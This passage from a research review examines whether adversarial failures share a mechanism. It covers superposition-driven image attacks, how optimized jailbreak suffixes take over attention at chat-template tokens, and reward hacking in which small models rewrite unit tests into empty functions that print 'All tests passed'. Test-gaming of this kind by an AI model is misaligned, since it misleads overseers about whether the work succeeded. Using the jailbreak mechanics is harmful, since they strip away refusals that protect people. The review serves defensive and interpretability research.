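In the example, this gives −1 for cat, +1 for dog and +1.4 for grass. About half of the attack's squared length goes into grass, which is irrelevant to the cat-or-dog question. The shortest attack reduces cat to about 0.95, raises dog to 0.85 and adds 0.07 units of grass. The image still contains more cat than dog, but a slightly larger attack would change the network's answer. With a third dimension, grass could be at right angles to both animals. Adding grass would then not help the attacker, who would have to raise dog above cat.

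One can predict the added grass exactly from the arrangement of the three directions, though it would seem arbitrary to someone who knew only that the network tells cats from dogs. Superposition could therefore explain adversarial examples as a weakness in how the network packs useful features together.

### Does interference cause the attacks?

Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation on networks that compress groups of input numbers into fewer dimensions and then decide which group has the largest sum. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. The average cosine similarity between successful gradient attacks and the formula's prediction was 0.97 for 6 groups, 0.96 for 30 and 0.92 for 90, with the groups compressed into a third as many dimensions in each case.

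These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. The network is linear and the formula gives its gradient, so a gradient attack should point in the direction it gives whether or not the features overlap. A replication provides a more useful comparison because it also tried random perturbations and kept those that succeeded. Their average cosines with the best attack were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 for the same three sizes. The successful random perturbations largely shared the optimized direction in the smallest network but much less so in the larger ones, while gradient attacks stayed closely aligned. This pattern is expected from the linear-classifier argument.

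Stevinson and colleagues found better evidence for interference by removing it. When they gave the network as many dimensions as groups, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they kept two dimensions and increased the number of groups from two to eight, the share of answers that survived attacks of one particular size fell from 100% to 25%. They also made one group's direction perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other groups then did not change its inputs.

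The arrangement of directions also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. When the groups were active independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 18% of attacks on one network worked on another. When neighbouring groups tended to be active together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 94% of attacks transferred. Patterns in the training data can therefore give separate networks the same weakness, as the features side of the 2019 dispute expected.

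Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, since rarer features can be packed together with less risk of interference. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though arranging features in opposite pairs made them temporarily less so. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared most closely, the one trained without adversarial examples had about twice as much interference.

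In toy networks, the test with as many dimensions as groups removed the overlap between features without removing any groups. This answers the objection that more features give an attacker more to work with, whether or not they overlap. The objection is harder to answer for real networks. Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, which seems to contradict the superposition account if features overlap more in narrow layers. But the amount of overlap depends on how many features each network learns, so the result isn't decisive.

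### From toy networks to image classifiers

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then forced the final activations through a bottleneck with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. An attack could change each pixel value by at most ε. The survival figures below cover only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

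| Bottleneck dimensions | Accuracy without attack | Survival at ε = 0.01 | Survival at ε = 0.05 | Transfer at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 42.1% |

Tighter bottlenecks made the networks more vulnerable and tended to increase transfer, as in the toy experiments. But even with ten dimensions, which are enough to keep ten classes at right angles, the stronger attack made almost 90% of the correct answers wrong. The bottleneck therefore explains only a small part of the vulnerability. The rest may come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Even the bottleneck's effect could have another explanation, because a network with 54% accuracy probably has many correct answers close to the decision boundary.

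The shared arrangement of classes also depended on the networks' mistakes. Cats and dogs tended to be close together in networks that confused them. When Stevinson and colleagues started instead from a network pretrained on millions of images, accuracy was close to 100%. The classes were then about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run.

Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with and without adversarial training. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly, by how well an SAE with a fixed number of features could reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, which suggests that they had less superposition. But anything else that made the activations simpler could also have improved reconstruction.

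Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. Attacks multiplied the number by 1.1 after the first layer and by 2 to 4 after the third block of layers. They expected an increase, because an attacker can exploit interference by slightly changing many overlapping features, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. If their account is right, the attacks have a common type of cause, but each one may involve many features rather than being concentrated in a few.

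Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Introducing it into a toy network creates weaknesses that weren't there before, but attacks also break the addition network, whose features are at right angles and so not in superposition. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in real networks, but acknowledge that they can't test this without a way to change superposition directly.

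### Hundreds of features in a vision-language model

The clearest evidence against attacks being concentrated comes from Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on several middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images.

Most of their experiments deliberately edited the model's activations. They averaged the activations for images of one class, subtracted the average for another class, and added the difference to the activations while the model processed a new image. With a strong enough edit towards "pizza", the model described a photograph of a chicken as a pizza with a thick crust. About 20 SAE features were enough to reproduce most of the effect of such edits, and those features responded to images of the relevant classes, so the model can represent a class largely through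 a few interpretable features.

They then used gradients to perturb the image itself so that the model would name a different class. The difference between the original and attacked activations usually involved hundreds of SAE features, though they had hoped that a few would explain these attacks too. The features that changed most seemed random and didn't correspond to the change in the model's answer. A perturbation that worked with one prompt often failed with others.

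This result counts against the idea that optimization alone makes failures easy to interpret. The attacker had full access to gradients and a specific target, and the model contained a short route to that target through about 20 features. Yet the search found a perturbation that worked without using any route the researchers could recognize.

But the comparison between 20 features and hundreds isn't quite fair, because the 20 came from averaging over many images, which removes what is specific to each one, while each attack was computed for a single image. Averaging the changes from many attacks with the same target might also leave a small set of shared features. Rajaram and colleagues reported the attacks briefly in an appendix and didn't compare them with random noise or ordinary misclassified images. They also didn't report whether different attacks changed the same hundreds of features.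 If the attacks did, they could still be concentrated on those features as a group.

Some evidence suggests that different attacks share a signal. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) used SAE features to detect attacks on vision-language models, and the detector still worked on kinds of images and attacks absent from its training data. But a detector that combined ordinary activations from several layers also did well, so the signal may not depend on a few SAE features. The signal might also come from a side effect common to all attacks, in which case it would help defenders detect attacks but wouldn't explain why they work.

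### Why the cases differ

Part of the difference may come from how researchers describe the activations. An attack on the adding network looks simple only because they know to look for frequencies. A wave at one frequency changes all 113 input entries, so someone examining the entries one by one would see a dense, noisy pattern. The attacks on LLaVA-NeXT might look equally simple in terms of features that nobody has identified yet, and an SAE trained on ordinary inputs may not find those features.

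However, the SAE features could probably express most of what made the attacks work, even if it took many features to do so. In an exploratory test on an image classifier, Stevinson and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. The attacks had reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. The reconstructions preserved most of that effect, restoring accuracy to only 1 or 2% in the earlier layers and 11% in the last one tested.

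The dense changes that Rajaram and colleagues saw don't support the superposition account either, because interference and an attack with no structure would produce much the same pattern. If attackers exploit features that overlap with the target, those features should be numerous and have no obvious connection with it, like the grass in the cat-and-dog example. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether the features that changed most have directions that overlap with the target class more than randomly chosen features do.

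The size of the task matters as well. The adding network performs one task, using the same seven or so frequencies for every pair of numbers, so any two attacks on it are likely to have features in common. A vision-language model uses different features for different images and questions, and small errors can build up across its many layers. Researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of the description by training an SAE on the adding network. If attacks on that network also seemed to change many unrelated features, the SAE would be at least part of the cause.

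The last difference is the attack's objective. Rajaram and colleagues optimized each perturbation for a single prompt, without requiring it to work with any other. An attack that had to work across many prompts and images, as the printed turtle's pattern had to work from many viewpoints, could not rely on tricks specific to one of them. It might instead act on features that the model uses more generally. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations and jailbreaks may be too constrained to activate the particular combinations of features that interference requires. If so, a jailbreak suffix that works on many requests may exploit a different kind of weakness from a perturbation made for one image.

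## Do optimized jailbreak suffixes work through one mechanism?

Many GCG suffixes work even on requests that weren't used to find them, although they look like unrelated strings of gibberish. If they all act on the model in the same way, optimization concentrates failures in language models much as it does in the small networks that add numbers.

Chat models receive a user's message inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the last of these tokens. Information gets from one token to a later one only through attention, in which each token's activation takes in a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. A suffix can therefore affect the answer by two routes, because attention can carry its information to the template tokens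 before the answer begins, or directly to the words of the answer as the model writes them.

Early evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined one optimized suffix on a small Qwen model. The suffix suppressed a direction that the model needs to refuse, while a random suffix of the same length left that direction highly active. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful request, but with the optimized suffix in place they attended to the suffix instead. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that one suffix on one model couldn't establish how suffixes work in general.

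### From the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. A separate model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with harmful aims, and an attack counted as successful if it scored at least 0.65. A suffix's universality is the share of requests on which it succeeds. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests and the strongest on 20 to 60%, although the search for each suffix had used only one request.

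The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, because Ben-Tov and colleagues also kept suffixes from the intermediate steps of each search. Suffixes from the same search probably resemble each other, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

To find out which route matters, they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time, in every layer. Blocking attention to the template tokens made nearly every attack fail (a flip rate close to 1). Blocking attention to other parts, such as the opening words of the answer, stopped attacks only occasionally.

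A model that starts by agreeing to a request tends to continue, so the suffix might work only by making the model start that way. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by forcing the answer to begin with agreement and then blocking the same connection. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The template tokens must therefore carry something from the suffix that affects the answer beyond its opening words.

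These experiments show that the connection is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack making the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the suffix that hadn't worked. Also copying the outputs for the first few words of the answer raised the success rate only slightly.

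The failure is localizable by the usual causal tests, since cutting the connection stops it and transplanting the result causes it. But the tests narrow it down only to a handful of token positions. The interventions covered every layer at those positions, so they don't identify a small set of components the way the adding network's frequencies do.

These tests alone also don't show whether the route has anything to do with optimization. The template tokens come between the user's message and the answer, so a model could plausibly gather information from any message there. An ordinary instruction at the end of a message, such as a request to answer in capital letters, might depend on the same connection. To show that optimized suffixes are special, researchers have to compare them with other text in the same position.

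### Measuring how far a suffix takes over

For this comparison, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, the attention output at the last template token is a list of numbers Y, which is the sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If Y_T is the total contribution from some group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the group's dominance is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

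This is the fraction of the total output, Y, that the group supplies, counting only the part of its contribution that lies along Y. Suppose Y has two numbers, and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (−1, 1) and all other tokens (2, 0). Y is then (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The dominance score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.7 for the suffix, −0.1 for the request and 0.4 for the other tokens. The scores add up to 1 because the contributions add up to Y. A negative score means that the part of the group's contribution along Y points in the opposite direction to Y.

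They calculated dominance for 30 harmful requests with six kinds of suffix, all about 20 tokens long:

- random characters or words
- an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about wombats
- an instruction about style
- a forceful demand for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- a hand-written attack that forcefully demands cooperation
- GCG suffixes, both successful and unsuccessful

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, including the hand-written attacks. The request's dominance was also much lower with a GCG suffix. In one example, the request's influence on the last template token began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix supplied most of the attention output after layer 15. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this takeover "hijacking".

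The hand-written attacks are the most useful comparison because, like the GCG suffixes, they occupy the same position in the prompt and are meant to override the request. They dominated the template tokens much less than the GCG suffixes, which were found by automated search. The comparison would be stricter if it included only hand-written attacks that succeeded, since the others might have low dominance because they are weak.

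The average suffix also became more dominant during the searches, much as the theory of concentration predicts. This happened even though GCG's objective rewards only an agreeable opening to the answer and has no term for attention.

A weaker form of takeover may be common to all jailbreaks. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention drifts away from the unsafe part of a request across several models and jailbreak methods. Optimization might therefore mainly strengthen an effect that hand-written attacks also have.

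If takeover makes a suffix effective, the suffixes that work on the most requests should also be the most dominant. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the universality of 350 suffixes with their average dominance. They found no relationship in the first and last layers. The relationship was strongest in layer 20, where the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest correlation in any layer was 0.62, across 100 suffixes.

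The relationship held even among attacks that the model refused. So a suffix's dominance on a request where it fails still gives some indication of how well it will work on others, and dominance isn't just a sign that the model is about to comply. The trend also appeared when dominance was measured on a single harmful request. The most universal suffixes all had high dominance, but many suffixes with similar dominance worked on far fewer requests.

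### Weakening the connection

The same findings suggested a defence. A defender doesn't know in advance whether a message contains a suffix or where it is, so Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at all the attention connections from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced the strongest 1% to a tenth of their strength. They tested the method on 1,500 attack prompts for each of three models and also measured its effect on two ordinary benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and AlpacaEval measures how often a grader prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

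| Model | Attack success | MMLU accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% → 9% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 24% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

All three models start at 60% because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of prompts of which 60% had succeeded before, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. The drop is therefore more informative than the starting level. Even if every remaining success came from a prompt that had worked before, the method stopped about 84% of the successful attacks on Gemma, 73% on Qwen and 61% on Llama.

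The small losses on the benchmarks matter as much as the drop in attack success. Together, they show that very few connections account for most of the attacks' success but little of the model's ordinary performance, which is the best evidence that the mechanism is fairly narrow.

However, the test used only existing suffixes, all found by searching against the undefended models, so it doesn't show that every possible suffix works the same way. An attacker who searched with the defence in place might find suffixes that spread their influence over more connections, or that work without dominating the template tokens.

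### Do different suffixes activate the same features?

High dominance shows that the suffix supplies most of the information reaching the template tokens, but two dominant suffixes could supply quite different information. One way to check is to compare the SAE features they activate. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, which studied whether inserting an SAE into a model protects it from jailbreaks. They collected suffixes optimized against different models with either GCG or a gradient-free method, recorded which SAE features each suffix activated most strongly, and calculated the Jaccard overlap of those features between pairs of suffixes.

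The average overlap was 0.36 between suffixes but 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why some suffixes work on models they weren't optimized for.

Random text is a weak baseline, though, and another of their measurements shows why. They also compared random texts with each other, and found an average overlap of 0.33, almost as high as the overlap between suffixes. The results for GCG differ by model:

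| Model whose SAE supplied the features | Suffix with suffix | Random text with random text | Suffix with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Any two distinct kinds of text would produce a similar pattern. Recipes share more features with other recipes than with legal contracts, even though no optimizer has driven them towards a common mechanism. The overlap of 0.36 shows that suffixes differ consistently from random text, but it doesn't show that they are unusually similar to each other. Llama may be an exception, since two suffixes there share about 43 of their 79 most active features, compared with about 35 for two random texts.

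A better baseline would be failed suffixes from the same searches. They look much like the successful ones, so features that respond only to gibberish should appear in both groups. Features found mainly in the successful group would be better candidates for a mechanism. Researchers would then have to remove those features to see whether the attacks stopped working.

Saiyed and colleagues also studied the gradients that guide a GCG search. At each step, the gradient is a table with one row for each of the suffix's 20 tokens. The table's rank ranges from 1, if all the rows are multiples of one direction, to 20, if they are all independent. Rows in real gradients are never exact multiples of each other, so researchers use an effective rank, which gives little weight to minor components. The average effective rank was 1.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.85 for Gemma-2-9B. In both models, one component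 accounted for about 98% of the gradient's squared size.

At each step, then, the gradient pushes every position in the suffix in nearly the same direction. This fits the attention experiments, since the gradient at every position has to pass back through the same few template tokens. But the gradients for ordinary text might also have a low effective rank, and Saiyed and colleagues give no figures for comparison. The direction also changes during the search, with an average cosine of only about 0.5 between the gradients at successive steps. The suffixes as a set may therefore not be concentrated in a few directions, even though the gradient at each step is.

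The evidence that attacks converge on particular components is firmer for smaller networks that screen prompts for safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* found that independently optimized attacks on these networks relied on a small, interpretable set of neurons.

### Which concepts shift

SAE features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, started instead with a list of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts related to AI safety, such as genuinely pursuing a goal and reward hacking. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories gave a direction for the concept.

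They then ran a faster version of GCG against three chat models, using one set of 520 harmful requests and another of 100. They compared each model's activations just before its answer, with and without the suffix. On the larger set, the attacks raised the success rate from 1.5% to 57% on Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate reached only about 10%.

Most of the largest shifts were towards the unsafe side of a safety concept. In Qwen, the activations moved from resisting hypothetical framings towards accepting them, from rejecting harmful requests in code towards fulfilling them, and from refusing help with biological weapons towards giving it. These shifts did not require the suffixes to contain a hypothetical story or a coded message. In Gemma, the largest shift was towards disclosing secrets during role-play. The two largest in Llama were towards gaming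 a model of human preferences and pursuing a proxy instead of the true objective. Neither has an obvious connection with answering a harmful request.

Scherbakov and colleagues list the ten concepts that shifted most for each model on each of two sets of requests. Qwen's two lists contain the same ten concepts, Gemma's share eight, and Llama's share six, out of more than a thousand candidates. Within a model, then, suffixes for different requests have much the same average effect. Lists from different models overlap little. On the larger set of requests, Qwen and Gemma share three of their top ten concepts, Llama and Gemma share one, and Qwen and Llama share none.

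Many of the 1,036 concept directions nearly coincide, so the concepts' names make the effects look more varied than they are. By the formula used earlier for the effective number of failure types, Qwen's directions amount to only about ten. A suffix that simply moved the model from refusing towards complying would shift dozens of concepts at once, from "bioweapon refusal" to "policy-bound refusal", so the ten entries on a list are not ten separate mechanisms.

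However, that overlap doesn't explain why the results differ between models. The pattern of similarities among the concepts is almost the same in all three models, so a push towards the same concept should produce similar lists in each. It seems more likely that the suffixes have different average effects in Qwen and Llama. These averages include hundreds of attacks, some of them unsuccessful, and could hide much variation between individual suffixes, as averaging may have done for the image edits that Rajaram and colleagues studied.

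Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the shifts matter by pushing the activations back. For each model, they took the five concepts that had shifted most at one layer and added each concept's direction separately, scaled to half the activation's length, just before the answer began. As a control, they did the same with three random directions. The scores below are average harm ratings from 0 to 1 on the larger set of requests.

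| Model | Attack alone | With a concept direction | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, the random directions used as controls also lowered the score considerably, by about a third as much as the concept directions did, so any large disturbance must be able to break some of the attacks' effect. In Llama, random directions made almost no difference, so nearly all of its smaller drop is specific to the concepts. The attacks on Gemma were too weak for us to learn much from its figures.

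Scherbakov and colleagues chose the five concepts using the same requests they tested them on. This probably exaggerates the effect only slightly, because they chose the concepts by how far each had shifted, not by how well it reduced harm. On 100 harmless prompts, the share of refusals never rose above 0.6%, so the steering didn't work by making the models refuse everything.

Pushing an activation back by half its length shows that these directions can control whether the model complies, but a push that strong might restore refusal even if the suffix had worked in some other way. Blocking the suffix's attention tests more directly how the attack works, because it removes the attack's influence without adding anything new.

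### Where models and suffixes differ

In experiments by Saiyed and colleagues, GCG suffixes had a median success rate of 55% on the model they were optimized against but only 9% on other models, which suggests that chat models don't all have the same weakness. The SAE features that suffixes activated also overlapped more within a family of models, such as Gemma, than between families. Suffixes for different models may well all act through the template tokens, since every chat model has them, but the changes they have to make there seem to depend on the model.

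The most detailed comparison between models comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They then tried to predict which of the 990,000 combinations would succeed, using three measurements:

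- how active the refusal direction is for the request alone
- how far the suffix pushes the activation away from refusal
- how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions

A stronger push away from refusal made success more likely in all four models, and it was the best predictor in three of them. In Vicuna-13B, how active the refusal direction was before the attack predicted success better. After Ball and colleagues controlled for the other measurements, movement in other directions was associated with more success in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B but less in Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B.

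Together, the three measurements and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success for Qwen, 59% for Llama 2 and 50% for Vicuna, but only 19% for Llama 3.2. Pushing the activation away from refusal thus explains most of the variation in some models and a small part of it in others. Similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one would work on the other, so suffixes are unlikely to mainly exploit the topic of the request.

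Refusal may not be a single target. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites later work that found several independent refusal directions, and evidence that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without changing whether the model internally classifies a request as harmful. Two suffixes could therefore dominate the same template tokens but stop the model from refusing by acting on different directions.

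This could account for some of the variation that dominance doesn't predict. A rank correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in how suffixes rank on universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30), which leaves about 70% unexplained. The confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from about 22% to 38%, and would be wider if it allowed for suffixes that came from the same search. Dominance measures how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, but not which way that output pushes the model. Ball and colleagues measured the push but didn't trace it to particular tokens. Measuring both for the same suffixes would show how much of the remaining 70% comes from what a dominant suffix writes into the template tokens.

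## Does training for reward settle on one exploit when tests give the reward?

Every program that passes the unit tests gets the same reward, so the exponential tilting formula predicts that training won't favour one way of passing over another. But the two small models that could rewrite their own tests kept ending up with the same exploit.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang followed the training of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion weights) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They chose models from late 2024 because newer ones have usually already had reinforcement learning on similar tasks and might have learned their hacks that way. Each of the 200 training steps used 16 LeetCode problems, mostly of medium or hard difficulty, with 16 attempts at each.

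The training algorithm, GRPO ("group relative policy optimization"), compares attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean)/SD

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose one of the 16 attempts passes the tests and earns 3.5 points, while the others compile but fail and earn 0.5. The successful attempt has an advantage of 3.9, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail this way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5, so they have the same advantage.

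### Failure, retreat and return

For roughly the first ten steps, many attempts replaced the tests with new ones that still checked something. In one, Phi had to write a function that decides whether two strings are one edit apart. One of the tests Phi wrote expected "False" for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart, so the function failed that test and the attempt earned only 0.5.

Between about steps 10 and 25, both models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, usually without success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but the new test functions checked nothing and just printed a message such as "All tests passed." These attempts earned the full 3.5 and soon dominated training. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with five random seeds for each model.

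Exponential tilting doesn't predict this, but a network uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing a rewrite on one problem also makes rewrites more likely on others. An empty test function scores no higher than a correct solution, but it works on every problem, whereas most honest attempts fail. When Wu and Tang trained Phi without write access, it solved about 15% of the LeetCode test problems. At that rate, an honest attempt averages about 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.95 points, even if all the code compiles.

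If that is the reason, making honest solutions more common should prevent the return to hacking. Wu and Tang tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

Using easier problems could have changed more than the amount of honest reward, so the researchers also made honest reward scarcer while keeping the problems the same. They capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is good evidence that the scarcity of honest reward drives the return, although a cap also slows the learning of honest skills, which would also make the models return to hacking sooner.

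Wu and Tang suggest that the models also learned from the honest phase what a passable output looks like, which helped them find the better hack. It's also possible that the models wrote an empty test function by chance, earned 3.5 points for it, and then wrote it more often. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

There were at least two ways to use the loophole, and during training the models stopped using the one that usually failed. This is more informative than the agreement between runs, since every run had the same loophole.

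By the end of training, Phi hacked in 99.9% of its attempts at test problems when it had write access, and Llama did so in 78.9%. Once the access was removed, Phi solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had access. The gap was proportionally much smaller on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, where Phi solved 57.3% and the copy solved 68.2%. Phi could still write code, so the damage was concentrated on the kind of problem where it had learned to cheat.

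### A direction for shortcuts

To look for the hack inside the network, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a worker whose performance metric counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problems. They ran 60 of the pairs through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the network. The average difference gives a "shortcut" direction:

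d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation for the sentence that takes the shortcut, and h⁻ is the activation for the honest sentence paired with it. An attempt's shortcut score measures how far its activation lies along d. The direction ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate during training with write access and stayed flat during training without it. The score separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. Wu and Tang also computed the shortcut direction separately from the original model and from the trained ones, and the results had cosine similarities of at least 0.99. This suggests that the model could already represent the direction before training, and that the hacks came to activate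 it.

It's less clear what the direction represents. Wu and Tang made directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in the same way, and found that neither tracked hacking nearly as closely. They conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. But several of their shortcut sentences are about gaming a metric or an evaluator, so "gaming a score" might describe the direction just as well. The control directions are also weak comparisons, because nobody would expect formality to predict test rewriting. A direction for "contains a test function" would have been a stronger one.

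### Taking the reward away

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score to change the reward. For each attempt, let z be the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average for attempts at the same problem. Attempts with a below-average score keep their reward r. The others get

r′ = r·(1 − ασ(z))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z grows, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The description of the method takes the score from the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at a problem share the same prompt and would get identical scores. Presumably the activation comes from the attempt itself.

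Wu and Tang's "discount" turns the reward negative at their setting of α = 2. Suppose half the attempts at a problem are hacks with the same high score, and the rest share a low one. Each hack then has z = 1, and its reward falls from 3.5 to −1.6. An honest attempt that compiles but fails still gets 0.5, which is now more than a hack gets. With α = 1, the hack would still get 0.94. This probably explains why Phi's hack rate was 84% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

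They also tried subtracting αz from the reward. In the same example, subtraction leaves the hack with 1.5 points, still more than an honest failure gets. If 15 of the 16 attempts are hacks, each hack is only slightly above average (z = 0.26), so subtraction leaves it with almost 3 points, while the multiplicative version gives it −0.45.

The table compares these penalties with two alternatives. One removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its attempts. The other penalizes attempts that another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges to be exploiting the evaluator. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model had write access and LeetCode accuracy when it did not.

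| Training | Phi: hacks | Phi: LeetCode solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: LeetCode solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from the AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
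| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty worked best on both models and recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also cut the hack rate from 79% to 18% on Qwen3-4B and from 75% to 16% on Qwen3-8B, two newer models already trained with reinforcement learning. When Wu and Tang applied it to training without write access, where there was nothing to suppress, LeetCode accuracy was 15.0% for Phi and 6.8% for Llama, almost the same as without the penalty.

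A successful penalty doesn't show that the direction causes the hacks. Any signal that identifies hacks could reduce them when used as a penalty in training, and the AI judge did nearly as well by reading only the code. Removing the direction comes closer to a causal test, and it left most of Phi's hacking in place. Perhaps the hacks never needed the direction, or perhaps the model learned to hack without it during training, as Wu and Tang believe. To find out, researchers could remove the direction from a model that has finished training and count how many of its hacks disappear. So far, the direction detects a concentrated failure well, but nobody has localized the failure.

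### When the signal appears

A detector would be more useful if it worked before the model finished its answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked signs of reward hacking token by token in three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on *School of Reward Hacks*, a data set of responses that game their evaluation criteria. They then trained SAEs on the last four layers and, for each layer, a linear classifier that uses the SAE features to estimate which version produced a token.

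Wilhelm and colleagues tested whether the detector generalized by applying it to versions trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average estimate rose with the share of hacking examples, though it levelled off in Qwen. They also compared the detector's classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms in a single number from 0 to 1, was between 0.76 and 0.95 for the mixtures.

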